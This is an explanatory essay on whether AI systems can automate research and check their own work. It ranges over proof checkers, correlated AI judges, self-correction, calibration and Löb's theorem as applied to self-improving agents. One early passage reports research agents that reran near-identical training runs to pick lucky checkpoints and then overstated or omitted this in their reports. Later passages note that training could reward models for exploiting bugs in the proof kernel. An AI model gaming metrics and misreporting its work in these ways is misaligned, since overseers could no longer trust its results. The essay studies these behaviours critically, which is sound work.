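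Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests something closer to invention. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and no internet access, to devise a new way of improving a model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen SDPO.

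Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains outside the scope of the task. The method also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Results vary by chance, so picking the best run raises the score even when nothing has improved. If identical runs typically differ from their average by about one point (a standard deviation of 1), the best of ten will score about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of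 this kind, perhaps because their agents had no single number to beat.

InnovationEval sets a high bar because it compares one attempt with a human method that succeeded. Many human researchers given the same time and computing would also have failed, but the comparison leaves them out. The test also doesn't isolate the quality of the ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still couldn't fully match its results, so part of the difficulty was putting a good idea into practice. Because they had probably seen the paper, neither experiment cleanly tests whether the models of late 2026 can come up with such ideas.

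In both experiments, people chose the question. The agents generated sensible hypotheses for it, and the shadow evaluations produced a few minor findings that interested the experts. One was that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly. There is much less evidence of AI systems posing their own research questions that experts then found important.

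### Whether AI research needs better questions

Patel's second argument is that this gap matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value a new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model more capable, which they can test by experiment. They could therefore gain a great deal from an agent that persistently tries combinations of known ideas. Patel's example is the transformer network, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented two years earlier. However, it is easier to see which combination was worth trying after it has worked.

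In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work is defining a measure that AI can improve without gaming it. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that useful methods often spread beyond the task that inspired them, as the transformer did after it was developed for translation.

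This is a reasonable answer as long as those measures still reflect what people want. But people chose the measures, which become less useful as models improve. Models went from under 1% to 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in eight months, and then someone had to devise a harder test.

Figures from the AI companies show rapid progress on tasks that people assign. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that the rise may partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers handed over.

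In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and chose which ideas to pursue. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic made a stronger claim in June, saying that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. This percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as a decision. If an agent makes 95 choices about settings and a person makes five about what to build, the person's five may matter more.

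How much the remaining human share slows things down depends on how much of the work it takes up. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share gets. If AI makes 90% of research a hundred times faster, research overall goes about nine times faster. If it speeds up only half of the work by that much, research goes about twice as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick gains in areas such as efficiency, where success is easy to measure, but doubt that these will lead to explosive progress. Patel would presumably put p much higher than they would. Neither side has measured p, and a ninefold speed-up would be dramatic even if people still chose every research direction.

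### Opening a new field

Ord considers the creation of new fields the most important work in the history of mathematics. Before probability theory, nobody could state a precise question about variance or independence. In the 19th century, mathematicians began to study curved spaces, fractals and spaces with more than three dimensions. Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them. It isn't obvious that they would have done so sooner if they had been better at proving theorems.

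But new fields have often grown out of specific problems. Pascal and Fermat laid the groundwork for probability while working out how to split the stakes of an unfinished game of chance. Curved geometry came partly from centuries of failed attempts to prove Euclid's fifth axiom from the others. In both cases, somebody noticed that the tools built for a problem, or the reasons for failing at it, were more interesting than the problem. An AI system that works on hard problems will have many chances to notice such things. The agents in the shadow evaluations did poorly at this because they treated a failed approach as something to report rather than a reason to look at the question differently.

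Patel agrees that AI has made more progress in mathematics on tasks such as finding counterexamples than on creating theories. Patel suggests measuring AI progress by, among other things, training a model only on texts written before 1700 and seeing how quickly it works out general relativity. This would be a good test of the harder ability, creating theories, because the model would have to invent curved geometry, which nobody had yet written about. Patel gives no results for such a test, and none of the 2026 proofs is a substitute for it. Ord's remark about the lack of evidence still applies best to creating theories, partly because a new field takes so long to recognise. If an AI system had founded one in 2026, mathematicians might need to use its concepts for years before they could tell.

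## How can a system check its own answers and decisions?

Many answers are much easier to check than to find, although it may take decades to judge whether a new field was worth opening. Finding the smaller factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1, from the last section, by trying the prime numbers in order takes more than ten million divisions, but confirming it takes a single long division. Filling in a sudoku can take an hour, but checking the completed grid only means looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box.

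Other answers are no easier to check than to find. Checking a trivia answer from memory requires the same fact as answering the question. Nobody can check a forecast about 2036 until 2036. A government can see what happened after it adopted a policy, but not what would have happened otherwise. Readers may never agree on whether an essay is good, because no procedure settles it. An answer is easy to check when it comes with evidence that takes little work to inspect, and a formal proof is the best case because it includes every step.

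### What a proof checker checks

In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a precise language. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) describes how a small, carefully written piece of code, called the kernel, checks each step against the axioms and rules of logic. The rest of the software helps users find proofs, and nobody has to trust it because the kernel rejects any invalid proof.

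The slides *Lean*, by the system's creator, give an example. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. To prove that 3 is odd, a user supplies k = 1, and the kernel confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3. If the user supplies k = 2, the kernel rejects the proof. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel checks every proof in the same way, by mechanically checking that the object has the right type, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

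Formal proof checking can catch errors that people miss. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof, and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, translated the results into Lean. The human authors noticed a gap in ChatGPT's draft only afterwards. Puzzled that the formal proof had gone through, they translated it back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

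The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel accepted it only because of a bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of an obviously false statement, and the developers issued a fix an hour after the report. Release notes from Lean (2026) record another bug that month, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A later release closed three more ways to prove a false statement, all reported by an OpenAI researcher using the company's internal models.

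Those three routes need deliberately constructed input, so an honest user is unlikely to come across them. But training that rewards a model for every accepted proof would also reward it for exploiting a bug. One defence is to run the proof through a second kernel that other people wrote.

No kernel can check whether a statement means what its author intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, run by Google DeepMind, in which contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful ones. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 more. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended, so a system could get credit for solving an easier problem. *h1* (2026) gives an example from a problem about the smallest triangle among a set of points. The Lean version allowed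 negative areas and let a triangle use the same point twice, so proving it would not have established the intended result.

Sometimes the original problem is unclear. In January 2026 Aristotle proved a version of Erdős Problem 728, but the wording on the problem's website was vague. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), nobody could be sure Erdős had meant this version. Another formal proof followed two days later, and the problem now counts as solved.

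Contributors to the Formal Conjectures collection look for such errors by proving simple facts that should follow from each definition. They also run automatic provers that try both to prove and to disprove each statement. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misstatements. It also helps if someone else wrote the statement before the proof existed. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used the collection's own statement with only technical changes, so the company couldn't have picked an easier one. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarises the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's criteria for accepting a Lean proof, which include a trusted statement and an independent kernel.

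### How much a second checker adds

Most answers don't come with a formal proof, so a system has to use checkers that make mistakes. Suppose a solver is right 10% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Only half of the accepted answers are right, even though the checker is right 90% of the time. Bayes' theorem is simplest here in terms of odds:

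odds after acceptance = odds before × P(accepted if right) / P(accepted if wrong)

The odds start at 1 to 9, and the checker multiplies them by 9, which makes them even. A second checker with the same error rates multiplies them by 9 again, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first checker's. The table shows what happens when the mistakes aren't independent.

| Accepted by | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share that are right |
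|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One checker | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two independent checkers | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Two checkers, the second also accepting half of the first's wrong answers | 81 | 45 | 64% |
| Two checkers that make the same mistakes | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The same checker is also less useful on harder problems, where fewer of the answers it checks are right. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project in which only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". If the checker in the example had screened them, about 38% of the accepted solutions would have been right.

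AI checkers are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

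effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges together were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge's 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions.

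"Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable reading that most people didn't. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models share errors, and that they share more when they are individually more accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two different kinds of AI judge and found that they were wrong in the same places.

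A model is the least independent checker of its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model in a fresh session whether the proposed answer was correct. The models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, although nobody told them whose answer they were judging. Solving the problem again didn't help much, because models that had been wrong gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time when they retried the question without seeing their first answer.

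A narrower check worked better. If the second attempt gave a different answer, the researchers had the model find the smallest visible difference between the two possibilities, such as which side of the body a shadow is on. A fresh session then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones. It helped because the model had to answer a different question.

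### Whether models can correct themselves

In 2023, asking a model to review its own reasoning usually made its answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models solve a problem, review the solution and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. It rose to 97.5% only when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model's answer was correct. The models could sometimes fix a mistake, but they couldn't identify which answers were wrong.

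The study also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Debate with nine answers in total reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains why good models have more to lose from revising:

change in accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × recovery rate − accuracy × harm rate

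The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a model fixes half of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. Its accuracy rises by 22.5 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but falls by 2.25 points if it starts at 95%, because it has few errors left to fix. At these rates, revision lowers accuracy when the model starts above about 91%.

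Zhang tested 29 openly available models. Revising their answers lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of the 28 tested on school mathematics. The mathematics accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, rose from 17% to 43%, even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Telling models more forcefully to change their answers did more harm than good.

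Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to find. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites other work from that year in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did. This makes sense, since a stronger model has already avoided the obvious mistakes.

A model can also use its own judgement by producing many answers and keeping those it rates as correct. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the resulting improvement the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. The single checker in the table therefore has a gap of 40 percentage points. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model tested, as expected if checking an answer requires knowing the same fact as producing it.

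On small sudokus, the largest model in one family solved only 9% of the puzzles, but picking out its own best answers added 17 percentage points. Smaller models from the same family gained nothing because, although the check is easy, they couldn't reliably apply the rules. With the checker held fixed, the gap shrank as the solver became more capable, because a better solver's mistakes were harder to spot. When models trained on their own verdicts, the gap nearly disappeared within two or three rounds.

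Developers can also train a model to check answers. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with a model that often accepted obviously flawed proofs. Mathematicians graded a set of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and reinforcement learning rewarded a verifier for giving similar grades. But a verifier could get full reward by giving the right grade for an invented reason, so the researchers trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws the verifier listed were real. With its help, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself.

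They then trained the proof writer to assess itself. At first, when it wrote and graded a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws, much as the research agents in the last section overstated their results. The new reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

A model that presents a worthless proof as perfect scores 0. If it correctly describes the proof's flaws instead, it scores 0.24, and if it produces a correct proof and recognises it as correct, it scores 1. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix the flaws before finishing.

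The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, it wrote many proofs and checked each one 64 times. Every proof that fully solved a problem passed all 64 checks, and when the system failed, it could usually identify what was wrong. Human experts, not the system, marked the final proofs. Self-checking can therefore be trained, at least where experts agree on what counts as an error and can supply the first few thousand grades.

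Feedback from outside the model is still very useful. On 100 statements from the Formal Conjectures collection, most of which had known proofs, Claude Opus 5 proved 39% in a single attempt and 68% when it could use Lean's tools. GPT-5.6 Luna went from about 27% to 62%. Lean's error messages give a model information that it can't get by rereading its own work.

### When the marker is the weaker party

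All these experiments assume that the answer key is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Experts supplied the numerical answers, which would be very hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 a problem.

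The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they rechecked these with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, their answers matched Astra's in every case.

Suppose an answer key is right on 95% of problems and a solver on 98%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 7% of problems, and the solver will be right in 71% of those disagreements. If the solver improves to 99.9%, it will be right in 98% of its disagreements with the key. Most of the answers that a grader marks wrong by following the key will then be right, and a model trained on those grades will learn to reproduce the key's mistakes.

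People could still settle these disputes because they knew from the disagreements where to look and knew how to do each calculation. Without web access, Astra solved 46 problems but also rejected two solvable ones as impossible. Checking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. This bias probably matters little here, because a model and an expert would rarely arrive at the same wrong number by accident, though they might if both used the same faulty formula.

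### How sure to be

A checker is more useful if it gives a probability instead of accepting or rejecting an answer. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model assigns 75% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 75 should be correct.

A model that is right 75% of the time could say "75%" after every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Steyvers and Peters therefore distinguish calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure of sensitivity is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 50%. GPT-3.5, an older model, reached 78% on multiple-choice questions, although it was overconfident overall.

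A system can be trained or rewarded to state its confidence honestly, but only if the scoring rule gives the best expected score to honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the result, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but a forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

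Squaring the distance fixes this. The expected penalty becomes 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, and stays at 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. In general, if the forecaster believes the probability is p and states q:

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is lowest when q = p, so the best strategy is to report the probability you actually believe. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The squared version is the Brier score, and the logarithmic penalty that trained the coin predictor is also proper. Ordinary exam marking isn't, because a wild guess loses no marks and might earn one. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for self-assessment uses the unsquared distance between the predicted and actual grades, so a model that gave its proof a 70% chance of being perfect and a 30% chance of being worthless would do best to grade it as perfect. This trains the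 model to pick the most likely grade, but not to report its confidence.

People and language models both tend to be overconfident, according to Steyvers and Peters. In one comparison on the same tasks, their confidence was about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both can improve with training. A good way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. According to one theory of human confidence, people do something similar in their heads.

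The probabilities that a language model assigns to possible continuations usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words, so the reader misses useful information about the model's reliability. People seem to form a separate judgement of their own thinking, whereas a model may not do so unless asked. Models are also worse than people at keeping their own beliefs apart from those of a speaker they are interpreting.

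Larger models have tended to be better calibrated, but calibration is still a problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six leading models in 2026 on recognising which answer a teenager had written, and found that their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The task is unusual, and a model could be poorly calibrated on it but well calibrated in mathematics. The paper also found that a model's explanation of a mistake didn't always fit its accuracy and confidence in other sessions, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the model will do better next time.

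### Good decisions with bad results

A decision is harder to check than an answer, because a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 55%. A doctor who chooses A has chosen well, even if her patient is one of the 40% who aren't cured. If a doctor instead picked one of the two at random, learning that her patient recovered would raise the probability that she had picked A from 50% to just 52%.

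People often give results too much weight when judging decisions. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that people rated the same medical decision as worse when they learned it had turned out badly. A system trained on the results of individual decisions could make the same mistake and learn to repeat lucky gambles.

One remedy is to score the forecasts behind the decisions. If it rains on only 50 of 100 days that were each given a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is almost certainly overconfident, since chance would rarely move the total more than about ten days from 70. A single dry day wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong. Such records therefore take time to build, and they are least informative about rare disasters. If someone gives a disaster a 1% chance each year, that estimate could be three times too high or too low, and decades of records might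 not show it.

A forecast record also can't show what would have happened otherwise. If an adviser predicts that unemployment will rise with a tax cut and fall without one, only one of these predictions will be tested. A randomised trial deals with this by letting chance decide who gets which option. The two groups are then alike on average, so each shows roughly what would have happened to the other. But small differences take many cases to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B at the usual standard of evidence, researchers would need about 1,500 patients on each treatment. They also can't randomise a decision that a country will make only once.

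When a trial isn't possible, a system may be able to learn from decisions others have already made. Suppose a hospital has records for 500 mild cases and 500 severe ones, and wants to compare two other treatments, C and D. Its doctors gave D to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones.

| | Mild cases cured | Severe cases cured | Total cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment C | 320 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 360 of 500 (72%) |
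| Treatment D | 90 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 290 of 500 (58%) |

C looks much better overall, but D cured more patients in both groups, 90% against 80% and 50% against 40%. D's total is lower only because the doctors gave it to sicker patients. To correct for this, an analyst divides each success by the probability that the patient would have received that treatment:

estimated success rate = (1/n) × Σ (result / probability of the choice made)

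The sum covers the patients who received the treatment being evaluated, n is the total number of patients, and each result is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. For D this gives (90/0.2 + 200/0.8) / 1,000, or 70%, and for C it gives 60%. The hospital could expect these cure rates if it gave every patient D or every patient C.

The method works only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' chances. If the doctors also avoided giving D to patients who looked frail, and nobody wrote that down, the estimate will be wrong. An AI system has an advantage because it can choose partly at random and log the exact probabilities. But very small probabilities make the estimate unreliable, since a patient who got the treatment after having only a 1% chance of getting it counts as a hundred patients. If the probability was zero for some kind of patient, the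 records contain no patients of that kind who got the treatment.

A system has no useful records for checking a decision that nobody has made before, and it can't run a trial either if the decision can be made only once. It can still write down its forecasts beforehand, including some that it can check early enough to change course.

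## Can a mind prove that its own reasoning is sound?

Every method of checking relies on something else being right. A person can check a memory against a diary, or a sum with a calculator, but still has to use their own reasoning to decide what the result means. If that reasoning is unreliable, their judgment of how reliable it is may be wrong too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. His answer wouldn't help, because an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

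### Checking a gauge by reading it

In a well-known example from 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a driver named Roxanne who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads, though she has never found out whether it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. She repeats this many times, at different fuel levels, until the gauge has a perfect record, and then concludes that it is reliable.

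In Vogel's story the gauge does work, so everything Roxanne believes is true. But she hasn't tested it, because a broken gauge would have given her the same perfect record. Her record is equally probable whether or not the gauge works, so it multiplies the odds by 1 in the formula from the last section.

William Alston called this problem epistemic circularity. It arises when someone uses premises from a source of belief to argue that the same source is reliable. To show that eyesight is reliable, for example, we could list many occasions when people saw something and were right. But to know that they were right, somebody had to look again or use another sense. Alston argued that we can't avoid this with any of our basic sources of belief, including memory and reasoning.

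Alston didn't think such arguments were always worthless. If perception is in fact reliable, the premises are well supported, and so is the conclusion. But a fortune teller could say the same about a crystal ball, so the argument doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that knowledge becomes too easy if a source can provide it before we know that the source is reliable, because Roxanne's procedure would then count as a way of learning about her gauge. But if we had to establish a source's reliability first, we would know nothing, because we would need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on until we ran out.

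### How much self-trust is reasonable

One reply is that some self-trust is unavoidable. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared our most basic assumptions to the hinges of a door, which must stay fixed for the door to turn. Crispin Wright argued that we are entitled to such assumptions without evidence, because without any we couldn't think about anything. Alston at one time defended self-trust on practical grounds, arguing that we need some way of forming beliefs to investigate any question, and that we would have no better support for a replacement than for the one we have.

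An agent's assumption that its reasoning is sound may be useful and still be false. That possibility alone gives the agent no reason to act differently, because if it distrusted all of its reasoning, it couldn't use that reasoning to choose something better. Self-trust is harder to defend when there is a particular reason for doubt. For example, someone who has been drinking needs a breathalyser to establish that they are fit to drive, because thinking it over and feeling sure isn't enough.

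Another reply appeals to coherence. Ernest Sosa held that the better kind of knowledge requires a body of beliefs that fit together and include an account of why their sources are reliable. James Van Cleve objected that this still makes knowledge too easy. Roxanne's beliefs about her tank, her gauge and its record, for example, fit together.

Agreement between two sources is much stronger evidence that they are reliable when they could have disagreed. Suppose a car has two fuel gauges, and each has a 50% chance of working. A broken gauge shows one of ten levels at random each day. If both gauges work, they always agree, and otherwise they agree one time in ten. After one agreement, the probability that both work rises from 25% to 77%, and after a second it rises to 97%. The driver can use each gauge to check the other without first establishing that either one works.

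This works only because broken gauges would usually disagree. If one faulty sensor supplied both, their agreement would show nothing, and the nine AI judges in the last section had a milder form of this problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction about eyesight. If our eyes failed at random, we would notice the many inconsistencies in what we saw, but we might not notice if they failed systematically. A mind can therefore find many of its own errors by looking for conflicts among its beliefs, but it will miss errors that fit together. It also needs memory and reasoning to recognise a conflict, so it never reaches a starting point that it has checked independently.

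### What a formal system can prove about itself

Mathematicians can state a version of this problem exactly. A formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), consists of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, true or false, so its proofs don't show that a statement is true.

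Proofs are strings of symbols, so a mathematician can encode them as numbers. Statements about numbers can then also be statements about proofs. Call the system S, and write □P for "S has a proof of P" and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The statement that S is consistent is then ¬□⊥, or "S has no proof of 0 = 1". Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any such system with enough arithmetic:

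if S is consistent, then S does not prove ¬□⊥

Even if S could prove its own consistency, the proof would give little reason to trust S. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent, just as Reid's liar would say that he is honest.

Trusting a system takes more than believing it to be consistent. It means accepting that if S proves something, then that thing is true, or □P → P. In 1955 Martin Löb showed how little of this S can prove about itself:

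if S proves □P → P, then S proves P

So S cannot prove that its proofs of P would be trustworthy unless it can also prove P. Gödel's theorem follows when P is a contradiction ⊥, such as 0 = 1. In that case □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that S is consistent, so by Löb's theorem a system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about S. First, if S proves a statement, S also proves that the statement is provable in S. Second, S proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q. Third, S proves □P → □□P, meaning that anything provable is provably provable. The proof also needs a sentence L that refers to itself: "If S has a proof of this sentence, then P." Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists and that S proves L is equivalent to □L → P. Now suppose that S proves □P → P.

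1. If L is provable, then □L → P is provable too, because the two are equivalent. By the second fact, S proves □L → (□□L → □P).
2. By the third fact, S proves □L → □□L. Together with step 1, this gives □L → □P.
3. S proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so S has just proved L.
5. By the first fact, S proves □L. Step 3 then gives P.

A stronger system can prove that S is consistent. For example, ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so a proof of that would require another system.

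### Why a careful agent can't approve its own copy

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that build similar agents, which build more in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Löb's theorem causes trouble for an agent that acts only on proofs. Suppose a robot runs a dam and opens or closes a gate only after finding a proof in system S that doing so will prevent a flood. It considers handing control to a faster robot that uses the same system and follows the same rule.

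1. The new robot will take an action b only if it has a proof that b is safe, which is □(b is safe).
2. The old robot can't work out all of the new robot's actions in advance. If it could, it wouldn't need a faster robot.
3. It therefore needs a general argument, that whatever the new robot does will be safe because the new robot will have proved it. This requires □(b is safe) → (b is safe) for every possible action.
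4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for actions that S can already prove safe. The old robot doesn't know which those are, and it can't prove the statement for all actions at once.

The old robot therefore can't approve a successor exactly as careful as itself, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the difficulty comes from giving general permission. The robot needs only one proof to approve a single action, but to hand over to a successor it must endorse every judgement the successor might make, and it can't even affirm that its own present reasoning is sound. By the same argument, the dam robot couldn't approve leaving itself switched on overnight.

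The old robot could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, whose soundness it can prove. That successor would need a weaker one still, so each generation could prove less. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. So the obstacle blocks the most natural argument for trusting a successor, but not every argument.

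Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so S proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem S then proves P, so both programs cooperate. Real programs can search only for proofs up to a certain length, and the proof of P may have to be longer than the proof of □P → P. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists how much longer as an open problem. Until someone solves it, nobody can say in general how much computing such programs would need.

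### A machine that improves itself by proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code and the goal, and according to *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, they also include whatever the designers know about the environment. While the problem solver runs, the searcher works through pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a program that provably increases the expected reward.

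For example, the machine might test whether a number just under a million is prime by dividing it by every smaller number. It could prove that divisors up to 1,000 are enough, because two factors both larger than 1,000 would multiply to more than a million. It could then rewrite its code to try only those divisors, which would give the same answers with about a thousandth of the divisions.

Before switching to a rewrite, the machine must prove that doing so is better than continuing to search for another one. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal because the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement when it could prove that waiting would be better. But the rewrite is optimal only according to the axioms. If they describe the hardware wrongly, or if the goal isn't what the designers wanted, the machine can make a harmful change based on a valid proof. *Ethical Artificial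 Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents of this kind must also assume a prior over environments. If the axioms are inconsistent, the machine can prove that any change is useful, and Gödel's theorem prevents it from ruling this out using the same axioms.

The machine may also find very little to change. It can prove a fact about divisors, but it can't settle by proof alone whether to study chemistry before biology, because that depends on the world. The Löbian obstacle applies as well, since the value of a rewrite depends partly on later rewrites that the machine can't foresee. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) claims that if no rewrite is provably useful, people won't find one either, but this is true only of people who limit themselves to the machine's axioms and insist on proof. Programmers often make useful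 changes that they have tested but not proved to be useful.

### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

A self-improving system could use some other automatic procedure to accept or reject changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proved that any such procedure that always gives an answer will sometimes accept a change that isn't an improvement or reject one that is.

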